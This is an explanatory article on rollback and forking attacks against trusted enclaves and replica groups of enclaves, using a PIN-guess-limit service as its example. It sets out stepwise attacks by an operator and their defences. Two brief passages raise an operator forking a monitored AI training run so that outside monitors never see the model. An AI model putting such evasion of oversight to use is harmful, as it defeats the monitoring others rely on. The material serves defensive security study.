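# Rollback and forking attacks on replicated groups of trusted enclaves

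## What does a trusted enclave protect, and what does it leave to the operator?

A trusted enclave is a program, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the computer's operator. The operator, often a cloud company, controls the machines. It starts and stops enclaves, stores their files and carries their messages. Enclaves let a customer run code on the company's hardware without trusting the company, or an intruder in its systems, with the data. Researchers often call the technology a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The main commercial versions are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

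Rollback and forking attacks work without breaking an enclave's memory protection. In a rollback attack, the operator restarts an enclave from saved state that is genuine but old. In a forking attack, the operator makes one service follow two or more histories, so that different users, or a user and an auditor, deal with different versions of it. Both attacks are possible because an enclave depends on the operator for everything outside its memory, including its saved files. They matter wherever outsiders rely on a machine they do not control, such as one run by a messaging service that guards recovery keys or by a company that trains an AI model under an agreement to let others monitor the training.

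### Memory, measurement and attestation

An enclave can protect the key to a user's encrypted backup with a four-digit PIN. It releases the key to anyone who enters the right PIN, but it allows only ten guesses, and it saves the number of guesses used so that the limit survives a restart. If the PIN was chosen at random, an attacker who knows nothing about it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it within the limit.

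The messaging app Signal runs a service much like this, described in *Nimble*, a paper by Angel, Basu and colleagues on a cloud service for detecting rollback. Signal's users back up cryptographic keys under a short PIN, and the service stores a counter of guesses to stop an attacker from trying every PIN.

The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. This keeps the backup key and the correct PIN from the operator. The user also needs a reason to believe that the program at the other end of the connection is the one with the ten-guess limit, and measurement and attestation provide that reason.

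A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. In SGX, the hardware computes it over the enclave's initial code and data when the enclave is created (Jangid, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs*). Attestation is a statement, signed with a key that belongs to the hardware, that reports this measurement and platform details such as security patches. The user's phone checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with that of the published PIN program. If both match, the phone sends the PIN over an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

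The measurement covers the program as it was at launch. It is the same whether the guess count is zero or nine, so the user cannot tell from a valid attestation how much of the enclave's history the running copy holds.

### What the operator still controls

The operator decides when an enclave runs and can launch more than one copy of it. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues), an early system for protecting saved state, assumes an adversary who can cut the power at any moment, even during a protected operation. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024), a study of 29 blockchain designs that use enclaves, assumes an adversary who can run any number of instances of the same program.

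The operator also controls storage. An enclave has no disk, so it passes its files to the operating system and later requests them back. The operator can delete or alter a file, or keep every version and return any of them. The operator also controls message delivery. Encryption stops the operator from reading or forging messages, but the operator can drop, delay, reorder or repeat them, and can choose which copy of an enclave a given user reaches.

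The operator also controls scheduling, because the operating system decides which of an enclave's threads runs next. Jangid and colleagues warn that this exposes programs whose threads share data without proper synchronization. Suppose the PIN enclave handles two guesses in two threads. If the operator pauses each thread at the right point, both read a count of nine and then write ten, so the enclave has recorded ten guesses when the attacker has made eleven.

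Work on these attacks assumes that the operator cannot read or change enclave memory, forge an attestation, or break the encryption. Wilde and colleagues and Angel and colleagues also exclude side channels, which are leaks through, for example, timing and memory access patterns. Angel and colleagues concede that current enclaves do not withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine, a problem discussed in a later section. The attacks in this literature are worth studying because they need none of these methods, and an operator can carry them out by restarting programs and returning old files with the ordinary controls of a data centre.

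### Why sealed state can be stale

An enclave's memory is lost when the enclave stops, so the PIN program has to store its count on disk. The standard way to do this is sealing, which means encrypting the state under a key that only the same code on the same platform can derive. Wilde and colleagues describe the usual construction, in which the hardware derives this key by combining the enclave's identity with a master key specific to the platform.

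The encryption is authenticated, which means it hides the file's contents and attaches a tag that nobody can compute without the key. If the operator changes even one bit of the file, the enclave detects the change when it loads the file. The PIN limit still fails, even though the contents stay secret and the enclave detects altered files.

Even if the program saves each new count before it answers, after ten guesses the operator may hold eleven sealed files, one from before the first guess and one from after each guess. The real enclave made all of them under the real key. The operator now restarts the enclave and supplies the earliest file. The check on loading uses only the file and the key, and neither has changed since the enclave wrote that file, so the check succeeds. The count reads zero, and the enclave allows ten more guesses. A thousand rounds cover all ten thousand PINs. Angel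 and colleagues describe the same attack on a service like Signal's, in which the attacker makes some guesses, crashes the application, rolls back the counter and retries.

The file carries no guarantee of freshness, the property that a piece of state is the latest version and not merely a genuine one. Angel and colleagues define this precisely using linearizability, a correctness standard for concurrent systems that requires a read to reflect any write that finished before the read began. Encrypting and authenticating a file can't establish its freshness, because freshness depends on whether a later version exists.

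A version number or date inside the saved file does not by itself show that the file is the latest. A restarted enclave can verify that it has version 3, but it needs a record kept elsewhere to rule out a version 4. In this set-up, the operator supplies everything the enclave receives from outside, including that record.

Old data is much easier to detect on a live connection. Under AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), a protected virtual machine and the chip's security firmware number the messages they exchange, and the firmware rejects any that arrive out of sequence. The operator's software carries these messages but cannot pass off an old one as new, because both ends keep the current number in protected memory. An enclave that has just restarted has no such number. Parno and colleagues distinguish a classic replay attack, which repeats a message to a recipient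 whose own state is current, from a rollback attack, which also returns the recipient to an earlier state.

### State continuity

The PIN enclave needs state continuity, the general guarantee that an enclave resumes from its latest state and that its history never splits. Resuming from the latest state doesn't prevent a split by itself, because two copies could each start from the same up-to-date file and then diverge.

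Parno and colleagues divide the guarantee into safety and liveness. Safety means that an adversary cannot force the program into an invalid state, or into a valid state by an invalid step. If the program counts guesses, a count of minus three would be an invalid state, and going from seven back to zero would be an invalid step even though zero is a valid count. Liveness means that a crash must not leave the program unable to continue. These goals conflict, since a program that refuses every file it cannot prove to be the latest may lock out its honest user after an ill-timed power cut. In *Ariadne*, Strackx and Piessens accept that after an interruption the program either recovers its last stored state or stops because it detects that someone has tampered with that state.

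Keeping memory confidential is not enough to protect a secret if its release depends on past events. In the attack on the PIN enclave, the operator never reads protected memory. The enclave releases the backup key because it follows its rules correctly from the wrong state. Other programs can fail in the same way without leaking a secret. Parno and colleagues describe an attacker who rolls back a password checker to undo a password change, and Angel and colleagues mention reversed payments and a virtual machine returned to an operating system with a known flaw.

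State continuity does not include availability either. The operator can always switch the machine off, and no program running on it can prevent that. Parno and colleagues exclude such denial of service from their model for this reason. Angel and colleagues' design principle, based on the same fact, is that the trusted code should guarantee only safety and that an honest provider will keep the service running out of self-interest. A user of the PIN service can therefore demand at most that it answer from the latest count or not answer at all.

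### Where enclaves keep their long-term keys

SGX protects selected parts of an application in what is called a process enclave. TDX and SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, which the industry calls a confidential virtual machine. Intel (2025) describes SGX and TDX in similar terms. Both kinds of enclave lose their memory when they stop and depend on the operator for storage. They differ in how they recover a long-term key after a restart, and so in what an operator has to copy or replay.

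A process enclave under SGX normally derives its sealing key from the processor it runs on. According to Jangid and colleagues, the developer can restrict the key to enclaves with the same measurement or make it available to every enclave signed by the same developer. The second choice lets an updated version of the PIN program read the old version's files. In both cases, the sealed state can be read only on the same machine. Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* that this conflicts with cloud practice, since providers routinely move virtual machines between physical computers.

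With confidential virtual machines, the key has more often come from elsewhere. *Loose SEAL*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, noted that TDX lacked SGX's sealing keys and listed two common substitutes. One is a persistent key in a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip. The other is to keep no durable local copy of the state and recover it from other machines.

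Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)* describes a third arrangement, in which a TDX machine obtains its key from a small SGX enclave on the same processor. The TDX machine produces a hardware report that contains the hash of a public key, and the SGX enclave verifies the report's authentication code. Only the processor that generated the report can verify this code, so a successful check confirms that the two share a chip. The enclave then derives a secret from its SGX sealing key and returns it encrypted. The host computer carries the messages but cannot read the secret.

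The gap in TDX may be closing, since the May edition of the TDX module's base specification (Intel, 2026) includes a section on platform-bound sealing. But it disclaims any guarantee that future products will offer the interfaces it describes, so a customer would still have to check what a particular cloud provides.

On AMD's platform, a SEV-SNP virtual machine can request a key from the security firmware, and the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* lists sealing as one use for it. AMD makes the measurement an optional input to the key. If a developer omits it, a machine with different code could derive the same key, provided that the other inputs match. The root of the key can be either a key derived from secrets unique to the chip or one derived from seeds that AMD allocates to a cloud provider.

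None of these keys identifies a single running copy. Wilde and colleagues state that two enclaves running the same program on the same platform share a sealing key, and that enclave hardware offers no way to tell them apart. Their analysis covers SGX-based systems, and the second statement does not fully hold for SEV-SNP. AMD's firmware generates a report ID for each virtual machine, keeps it for the lifetime of that instance, and includes it in every attestation report. An outsider who sees reports from two copies can therefore tell that there are two.

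The report ID is not an input to the derived key, so a second copy launched with the same settings can open the same sealed files. An honest restart also creates a new instance with a new ID, so a user who sees an unfamiliar ID cannot tell from the report alone whether the old copy has stopped or is still serving someone else. TDX also has an identifier unique to each virtual machine. Intel's specification uses it when one protected machine reads management data about another, and it can help a remote user only when attestation reports include it.

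### Replica groups and majorities

When an enclave restarts and cannot tell on its own which file is the latest, other enclaves might still have that information in memory. A replica group is a set of enclaves that keep copies of one state and act as one service. Companies already run such groups to keep a service available when a machine fails. An operation takes effect only after a minimum number of members, called the quorum, have agreed to it.

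Suppose the PIN service runs on five enclaves, A to E, with a quorum of three. A guess counts once three enclaves have recorded the new total. To find the current total, the service reads from any three enclaves and takes the highest figure. If A, B and C recorded the seventh guess and the service then reads from C, D and E, it gets seven from C even if D and E still have six.

At least one member always takes part in both a write and a later read. If the set *W* took part in the write and the set *R* in the read, in a group of *n* members, the two sets share at least |*W*| + |*R*| − *n* members. Here that is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. In general, any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, because their sizes add up to more than *n*. A quorum of two would break the guarantee, because A and B could count one series of guesses while D and E counted another, and the service would have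 forked.

Designers like majority quorums because they also tolerate failures. A group of 2*f* + 1 members with a quorum of *f* + 1 keeps working when *f* are down, so a group of five enclaves can lose two. Angel and colleagues use such a group, and their service stays available while a minority of its trusted members have crashed.

The counting argument holds only if C, the shared member, still has the total it recorded and there is only one C. Both assumptions are reasonable when independent, honest parties run the servers. But a single operator who runs all five enclaves can restart C from an old file, or start a second C and connect it to D and E.

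## How can an operator roll back or fork a group of enclaves?

An operator can split a group of five enclaves by rolling back or cloning just one of them, because two majorities may share only that enclave.

### Rolling back and cloning a single enclave

Wilde and colleagues describe both attacks in one notation. An enclave *E* in state *s* receives an input *i* and computes its next state with a function *f*. If *E* starts in *s*₀ and receives *i*₁ and then *i*₂, an honest run passes through

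*s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁) and *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *i*₂),

and *E* seals each new state to disk.

To roll back *E*, the operator stops it after it has sealed *s*₁, restarts it and supplies the file with *s*₀. The enclave then processes *i*₂ and reaches *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂), a state that omits the effect of *i*₁. In the PIN service, *s*₀ might be a count of six guesses and each input one more guess. After the attacker makes two more guesses, the count is eight in an honest run but only seven in the rolled-back run.

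To clone the enclave, the operator leaves *E* running and launches *E*′, a second instance of the same program, from the same *s*₀. It gives *i*₁ to *E*, which moves to *s*₁, and *i*₂ to *E*′, which moves to *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂). The clone is now in the same state as the rolled-back enclave. But *E* is still running with *s*₁ in memory, so the operator can keep both histories going and choose which enclave answers each user. A clone can also have the same effect on a user as a rollback. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) describes an operator who sends one transaction to a clone, waits for the clone to confirm it and then shuts the clone down. The user's confirmed transaction is lost, as it would be in a rollback.

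A defence against old files may not stop cloning. An SGX program can use a monotonic counter, which can only go up. The program raises the counter at each save, writes the new value into the sealed file and later refuses any file whose value does not match the counter. It will therefore reject *s*₀ once the counter has increased, but two clones can still both load *s*₀ while it is the latest state. Briongos and Soriente (2023) find in *No Forking Way* that, against a program with such a counter, the clones have to run at the same time, between two state updates. If *E*′ starts only after *E* has sealed *s*₂, it must load *s*₂ and so continues the same history.

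*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes live cloning, which duplicates a running program together with its memory, from non-live cloning, which duplicates only the code and the saved files. SGX blocks live cloning because the processor encrypts each page of enclave memory and tracks which enclave owns it, so the operator cannot give a copied page to another enclave. Sealing blocks non-live cloning across machines because a second computer cannot open the saved files.

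SGX does not prevent an operator from making non-live clones of an enclave on a single machine, and only the machine's resources limit the number of copies. The copies share a sealing key, so if a customer attests one copy and sends it a secret, every other copy on the machine can read the secret once the first copy seals it to disk.

Confidential virtual machines also lack state continuity. *Chimera* (2026), a recovery design for replica groups in these machines, treats this as a problem common to both kinds of enclave.

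### Rolling back one member of five

Take the PIN service again, with enclaves A to E on five machines that belong to one operator, and a quorum of three. All five hold a count of six. A, B and C record the seventh guess, and D and E do not receive the message, perhaps because the operator held it back. Three members have recorded the guess, so it counts. The operator then needs three steps:

1. It stops C and restarts it from the sealed file with a count of six.
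2. It drops all messages to and from A and B, which looks like an ordinary network fault.
3. It sends the next guess to C, D and E. All three report a total of six, so the service takes six as the latest total and records the new guess as the seventh.

The attacker has now made eight guesses, but the count is seven. All five enclaves have followed their program. A and B still hold a correct record of the earlier guess, but their messages don't reach the other three.

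A larger quorum raises the number of members the operator has to roll back. Two quorums of size *q* in a group of *n* share at least 2*q* − *n* members, and the attack fails if even one shared member keeps its memory. In a group of five, the operator has to roll back one enclave if *q* = 3 and three if *q* = 4, but with *q* = 4 the service stops whenever two members are down. The larger quorum adds little protection against an operator who controls all five machines, because restarting three enclaves is hardly more work than restarting one.

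Fault-tolerant designs are usually guaranteed to work as long as no more than *f* members fail. *Rollbaccine* (2025), a system that copies disk writes to several enclaves, acknowledges that this limit is realistic only if failures are independent, and that a malicious cloud provider could attack every machine at once. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) presents a storage design that lets any number of replicas roll back, but only if this does not happen too often, a condition that an operator who wants to break the service has no reason to respect.

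The same weakness affects the many replica groups whose members vote on which entry comes next in a shared log. These designs assume that each member votes once per position. *Chimera* points out that an operator can roll a member back after it votes, which lets it vote again. In the setting of *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018), an enclave that restarts from an old version of its log has no record of later messages, so its host can use it to send contradictory messages to different members.

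This is a serious problem for designs that put an enclave in each replica to prevent contradictory messages. The replication protocol Hybster, for example, relies on a small SGX enclave to issue trusted counter values. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) points out that Hybster's description assumes the platform can stop an adversary from saving the enclave's state and starting a new instance from it. The paper adds that SGX-based work had largely left this problem unaddressed. Hybster's security argument therefore holds only if something outside the protocol provides state continuity.

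C cannot simply refuse saved files, because three power cuts would then end the service. According to *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017), an enclave cannot both survive crashes seamlessly and prevent rollback without extra hardware. A restarted member can instead ask the other members for the current state, but this requires careful rules about which members' answers to accept.

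### Running one member twice

With a clone, the operator does not have to discard anything. Suppose again that all five enclaves hold a count of six. The operator starts a clone, C′, on C's machine from C's latest sealed file. It then connects A and B to C, and D and E to C′. A, B and C record one guess as the seventh, while C′, D and E record a different one.

Six enclaves are now running under five names, and each half has a quorum. The PIN service allows ten guesses and six have been used, so each half allows four more and the attacker gets fourteen in total. Within each half, the count rises by one with every guess, as it should. The operator can also connect an auditor to one half and everyone else to the other. As long as no message passes between the halves, neither side receives evidence of the other.

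The number of clones is calculated the same way as the number of rollbacks. The operator must clone every member that the two quorums share. In a group of five, that means one clone if a quorum is three members and three clones if it is four.

Groups without a fixed membership are even easier to attack. Fernandez and colleagues warn that the operator can start as many new instances as it likes and outvote the existing ones, even though it cannot control what any instance does internally. A group with fixed membership has a similar weakness during setup, before its members have exchanged keys. The operator can start two complete sets of members and let the members of each set exchange keys only with each other. Briongos and Soriente raise this problem with ROTE, a group of enclaves that keeps counters for other enclaves. ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent such a split. If the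 split succeeds, the operator can fork every application that uses the group's counters.

### The copy needs the member's identity key

Members of a fixed group recognise one another by cryptographic keys. D and E accept C′ only if it can sign messages with C's private key, so the cloning attack works only if C′ can recover that key.

In many designs, a clone C′ can obtain the same identity as the original enclave C. Wilde and colleagues found that most of the enclave-based blockchains they studied give each enclave a long-lasting identity, such as a key pair that the enclave creates once and seals to disk so that it survives a crash. A clone on the same machine opens the same file and obtains the same key. An outside key service does not prevent this by itself, because a service that releases C's key to any enclave with the right measurement will also release it to C′, which may then run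 on a different machine.

The alternative is an ephemeral identity, where the enclave creates a new key pair at every start and keeps the private key only in memory. Twilight, a payment network that Wilde and colleagues examined, works this way. A dishonest operator can run two enclaves and give both the same encrypted payment, but only the enclave whose public key the sender used can decrypt it.

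Ephemeral keys make honest restarts harder. When C returns after a real crash, it has a new key, and the group needs an agreed list of current keys to decide whether to admit the new key and retire the old one. If the operator can get D and E to accept the new key while A and B continue to use the old one, the operator can fork the group again. Ephemeral keys also don't prevent rollback if enclaves seal any state, because an enclave with a new key can still load an old file.

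SEV-SNP's report ID differs between instances, but it too helps only if D and E have stored C's previous ID and have a rule for what to do when it changes.

### Forks through migration

Sealing confines an SGX clone to the machine of the original, but Alder and colleagues showed how a careless migration tool removes the restriction. Their target is an enclave that already protects its sealed files with a hardware counter. The tool moves the enclave's memory to the new machine and leaves the counter behind. The fork then goes as follows:

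1. The operator starts the enclave on the source machine and announces a shutdown. The enclave creates a counter, raises it to 1 and seals its keys and state as version 1. The operator restarts it from this file.
2. The operator migrates the virtual machine to a destination, where the enclave carries on and uses a new counter on that machine.
3. The operator stops the enclave process left on the source machine and restarts it with the version 1 file. The source counter still stands at 1, so the enclave accepts the file.

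Two copies with the same keys are now running on two computers. Alder and colleagues apply the attack to Hybster's counter enclave and to Teechan, a payment system. In a replica group, the attack produces the C and C′ of the five-member example, even though every member checks a hardware counter.

Migration also makes a rollback possible if the enclave encrypts its files under a key that works on both machines, such as one from a key service. The operator keeps the version 1 file, lets the enclave continue to later versions and then migrates it. On its next shutdown, the enclave creates a counter on the destination machine and raises it to 1. The operator then supplies the version 1 file from the source machine, and its version number matches the counter.

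An earlier migration scheme tried to prevent a second copy by setting a flag that locks the source enclave. If the flag exists only in memory, a restart clears it. If the enclave saves the flag permanently, it can never move back to that machine, because a legitimate return looks the same as a fork. Alder and colleagues propose deleting the counters instead. A library inside the enclave destroys its counters on the source machine and waits for confirmation before sending the counter values and a portable sealing key to the destination over an attested channel. The library there adds the old value to a fresh counter, so the count continues from where it stopped. A version 1 file on the source machine no longer matches any counter, and SGX does not let anyone recreate a deleted counter under the same identifier.

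Later work on migration still addresses rollback and unauthorised cloning. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying each running application to exactly one system identifier. The design still needs a trusted party to enrol each machine, but not to supervise each migration.

### Returning to old code

An operator can also restore an old version of the program. If a developer makes the sealing key available to every enclave the developer has signed, old releases can derive the key as well as new ones. Suppose an early release of the PIN program had a bug that lets an attacker take control of it. The operator could launch that release on C's machine, give it C's sealed file and use the bug to extract C's identity key.

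This is worse than a clone because an operator with the key itself can sign anything in C's name from ordinary software, whereas a clone still follows the program's rules. Attestation would reveal the old measurement to anyone who asked for a report, but the enclave opens the file locally, without an outsider's approval. Members that check only C's signature would not detect the attack.

SGX offers a partial remedy. The developer gives each release a security version number, and an enclave can derive sealing keys only for its own number and lower ones. If the developer raises the number with each security fix, the flawed release cannot open files that the repaired release has sealed under the new number, but it can still open files from before the fix. A group that has patched a serious bug therefore needs new identity keys as well as new code.

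### How many applications are open to cloning?

Briongos and colleagues reviewed 72 SGX applications for rollback and cloning weaknesses. Their 2026 paper gives the full account of a review that Briongos and Soriente first reported in 2023, so the two papers are one body of evidence. They took the applications from two curated lists of SGX papers and projects. They excluded projects without documentation, and they also excluded libraries, frameworks and published attacks, reasoning that an operator can clone only a concrete running program. They counted an application as vulnerable only if the attack meaningfully exploited the enclave's state, so an attack that only stopped the service did not qualify.

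They found 14 of the 72 open to cloning, or 19 per cent. Of these, 11 had no protection against forking. The other three used monotonic counters and were safe from rollback, but an operator could still clone them. Seven of the 14 sealed no state, so rollback did not apply to them at all. By type of application, the results were:

| Type of application | Reviewed | Open to rollback | Open to cloning |
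|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted databases and key-value stores | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| General applications | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Key and password management | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Private search | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Blockchains | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine learning | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Networking | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Data analytics | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 6 | 14 |

More than twice as many applications were vulnerable to cloning as to rollback, which fits Briongos and colleagues' view that developers have paid attention to rollback but largely ignored cloning. Databases did worst, with nine of 14 vulnerable.

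The attacks fell into three classes. Five of the vulnerable applications, including Aria, are stores that keep their essential records in memory. Aria holds key-value pairs for clients who share a database, and it gives each entry a counter to detect old versions. To attack it, the operator starts two Aria enclaves and connects one client to each. Both clients attest their enclave successfully. One client saves a value under some key, and the other then saves a newer value under the same key. When the first client reads the entry, it gets its own outdated value. Aria's counters do not detect this, because each enclave has its own set and both sets are consistent.

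Another seven applications seal their state, and BI-SGX, a service for computing on private biological data, shows why a counter may not protect them. Data owners send records to the enclave, which seals them for storage in an outside database under an index number. Researchers later request a computation on the record at a given index. Jangid and colleagues found that the operator could return the wrong record, and they proposed taking the index from a monotonic counter and sealing it with the data. Briongos and Soriente implemented this repair and then broke it by running two copies of the enclave. They gave each copy a different record and paused whichever copy raised the counter first until the other had raised it too. Both copies then read the same value and sealed their records under that index, so the operator had two valid records and could return either one. BI-SGX's developers agreed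 to consider cloning in later releases.

The remaining two applications use an enclave to hide which user made which request. In PrivaTube, a video service, users send encrypted requests to a proxy enclave, which forwards them so that the video server cannot link a request to a person. The protection depends on several people using the same proxy at the same time. A malicious server can start a separate proxy for each user and watch which proxy requests which video. Every user still receives the right video, so users notice nothing wrong. A version check would not catch this attack because it doesn't touch stored data.

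None of the seven machine-learning systems was open to cloning. Two, DP-GBDT and Plinius, use monotonic counters to guard against rollback, and the reviewers judged that neither attack applied to the other five. The reviewers looked for ways to exploit an enclave's state, such as by causing inconsistent answers or loss of anonymity, but they did not examine whether a second copy of a training run could produce a model that an outside monitor never sees.

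The count has other limits. The 2026 paper says the analysis began with each project's paper or white paper, while the 2023 paper says the team analysed source code where it was available. Much of the work had to rely on documents either way, because 42 of the 72 projects had no complete open-source implementation. The lists contained 148 projects in the relevant categories, and 55 of them lacked proper design documentation. The team tested an attack in practice on BI-SGX, but for most of the others the verdict rests on reasoning about the design.

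The review can class a vulnerable system as protected. It lists Phala, a blockchain platform, as protected by its ledger, yet Wilde and colleagues, a team that includes three of the four reviewers, carried out a cloning attack on a local test version of it. The review is good evidence that designers often overlook cloning, even when they use counters. But its lists include many research prototypes, so it does not show how many commercial services are vulnerable. It also did not cover confidential virtual machines.

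### Detecting a second copy on the same machine

Briongos and Soriente also built CloneBuster, which lets an SGX enclave detect copies of itself without help from any outside party. It uses the processor's cache, a small and fast memory that programs on the chip share. The enclave fills selected parts of the cache with its own data and repeatedly measures how long it takes to read the data back. A copy of the enclave fills the same parts, which pushes out the first enclave's data and slows its reads. The enclave raises an alarm when the number of slow reads crosses a simple threshold.

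The design has to stop the operating system from steering two copies into different parts of the cache. The cache location depends on ten bits of a memory address. The enclave controls six of them and the operating system controls four. Every copy sets its six bits the same way and monitors all 16 locations that the other four can produce, so the copies always use the same locations. Each location had 16 slots on the test machine, so an enclave that fills 12 of them leaves too few for a second copy.

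The F1 score measures the detector's accuracy as the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of clones detected, so a perfect detector scores 1. With a video encoder running in the background, CloneBuster scored between 0.76 and 0.91 from a single measurement, depending on how many slots it watched. With 1,024 measurements it scored between 0.982 and 0.999. In tests of the attack on BI-SGX, it scored 0.999, missing 0.04 per cent of clones and raising false alarms in 0.15 per cent of cases. It slowed the tested programs by 4 to 5 per cent on average and added about 800 lines of code. An enclave needs the detector only during critical steps, such as between raising a counter and sealing a file, which limits the false alarms that would accumulate if it ran continuously.

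CloneBuster would detect C′ on C's machine. It cannot detect a copy on another computer, so it offers no protection once an operator has forked an enclave through migration or obtained its key elsewhere. Briongos and Soriente also say they designed it to defend against an intruder who has taken over the operating system, not against a malicious cloud provider. The enclave needs accurate details of the processor's cache, and a provider could supply false ones. The version they tested also does not handle an operating system that slows the thread CloneBuster uses as a clock, and they are unsure whether it detects every pattern of well-timed interruptions.

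Fernandez and colleagues instead use leases, an approach that also works across machines. A lease is a short-term permission to run, which a central service grants to one instance of an enclave at a time. The enclave checks its lease every second and before any system call that could reveal its state. If the operator starts a second copy, that copy cannot get a lease until the first one's expires, and a copy without a lease shuts down before it can answer anyone. The lease records are stored in a replica group that an operator could also try to fork, so the designers pin its members to particular machines and protect them with monotonic counters.

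## Can one machine remember which state is the latest?

A single machine can detect old state if it has a little memory that survives a power cut and that the operator cannot roll back. This memory is usually a monotonic counter in a protected chip. The enclave has to keep its saved file in sync with the counter, which is hard because a crash can occur after one is updated but before the other. Suitable hardware is also scarce on the cloud machines that run enclaves today.

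### How a counter exposes an old file

Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *ROTE*, set out the basic check. Suppose the PIN enclave has recorded six guesses and its counter stands at 6. When the seventh guess arrives, the enclave does three things:

1. It raises the counter to 7.
2. It seals the new guess count together with the number 7 and gives the file to the operator to store.
3. It tells the user whether the PIN was right.

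After a restart, the enclave opens the file that the operator supplies and compares the number inside with the counter. It rejects any earlier file, because that file's number is below 7. The counter takes up only a few bytes, however large the file is.

### A crash between the two writes

The enclave has to change both the counter and the file, and the power can fail after it has changed only one.

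If the counter rises first, a crash before the new file is written leaves the counter at 7 and the newest file numbered 6. The enclave cannot distinguish this accident from a rollback, so it rejects the file. No file numbered 7 exists, and the enclave cannot make one without first loading its state. Parno and colleagues point out that the program is then permanently unusable. For the PIN service, a power cut at that moment would destroy the users' backup keys.

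Saving the file first avoids this problem, as long as somebody keeps the previous file, but it lets the operator create two valid files with the same number. For example, an enclave might manage a payment account with its counter at 6. It saves a payment to Alice as version 7, and the operator cuts the power before the counter rises. The operator restarts the enclave from version 6 and submits a payment to Bob instead. The enclave saves a different version 7, raises the counter and confirms the payment. The operator can now restart it from the first version 7, which matches the counter but doesn't include Bob's confirmed payment.

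Storing a hash of the latest file instead of a number would distinguish the two versions. Parno and colleagues considered such a scheme. The enclave returns its new state and its answer in encrypted form, and releases the answer only after the operator commits to the new state. They rejected the scheme partly because the operator can learn something before committing. If a wrong PIN takes longer to process or produces a file of a different size, the operator can recognise a wrong guess, decline to commit the new state and try another PIN without the guess counting towards the limit.

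### Repeating the last request

Memoir, the system that Parno and colleagues published in 2011, lets an enclave recover from a crash by repeating its last request, and only that request. The protected chip stores a fingerprint of the full sequence of requests, which the enclave updates with a hash function:

*H*₀ = 0, *H*ₙ = Hash(*H*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ),

where *r*ₙ is the *n*th request and ‖ joins two pieces of data. A different request anywhere in the sequence would give a different fingerprint.

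Before passing each request to the enclave, ordinary software on the machine writes it to disk beside the current sealed file. The enclave then updates the fingerprint on the chip, processes the request and returns a new sealed file. If the machine crashes before storing that file, the software supplies the previous file and the saved request. The enclave takes the old fingerprint from the file, hashes it with the request and compares the result with the fingerprint on the chip. A match proves that the enclave had already accepted this request, so it processes the request again.

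An operator who crashes the PIN enclave during a guess of 4071 can therefore only submit 4071 again. The enclave must be deterministic, so that repeating a request from the same state gives the same result and reveals nothing new. Memoir therefore supplies the time as part of the request, draws random numbers from a generator whose seed is in the sealed state, and does not support multithreaded programs. The enclave also updates the fingerprint before it starts processing the request. Otherwise an operator could wait to see whether a guess took suspiciously long, crash the machine before the update, and act as if the guess had never happened.

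Parno and colleagues gave machine-checked proofs that the design keeps a program on one valid history. The proofs assume that the chip and the enclave's isolation work as intended. A careless host can still lose the saved request and lock the enclave, but cannot use that loss to restore an old state.

### Reducing the wear on protected memory

The chip in Memoir is a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, and its protected memory was slow and wore out with repeated writes. Parno and colleagues expected it to survive about 100,000 writes, so a program that wrote once a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. On their test computer, rollback protection added 76 milliseconds to each request, 43 for writing the request to disk and 33 for updating the chip.

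A second version, Memoir-Opt, keeps the running fingerprint in one of the TPM's registers, which does not wear out in this way but resets to zero when the machine restarts. A shutdown routine copies the fingerprint into permanent memory, so Memoir-Opt writes to that memory only twice per boot. Parno and colleagues estimated that the chip would last more than 136 years at that rate. The machine must have a backup power supply to give the routine time to run.

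An operator can unplug that supply and erase the register before the routine runs. The enclave therefore sets a marker in permanent memory whenever the register holds part of the history. If it later finds the marker set and the register at zero, it stops. The operator cannot refill the register with an earlier fingerprint, because every update includes a secret that only the enclave holds. Unplugging the supply can therefore disable the enclave but not roll it back. Parno and colleagues built both versions, but they did not install the shutdown routine in the machine's firmware, where it must be to run after a real crash.

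Later designs further reduced writes to permanent memory. *ICE* (Strackx, Jacobs and Piessens, 2014) describes a scheme for SGX that does not depend on secure permanent storage at every update. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) flips only one bit of permanent memory per update, the theoretical minimum. An ordinary binary counter flips four bits when it goes from 7 to 8.

### Intel's counters for SGX

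Intel once offered a counter service for SGX enclaves. It kept the counters in flash memory outside the processor, on a chip that also held the computer's start-up firmware. Matetic and colleagues measured the service and found that raising a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the computer, and reading one took 60 to 140. The memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. An enclave would reach that limit in about three days if it saved its state every 250 milliseconds, or in two years if it saved once a minute.

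*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) gives a somewhat faster limit of one increase every 50 milliseconds. That still allows only 20 saves a second, too few for a busy database.

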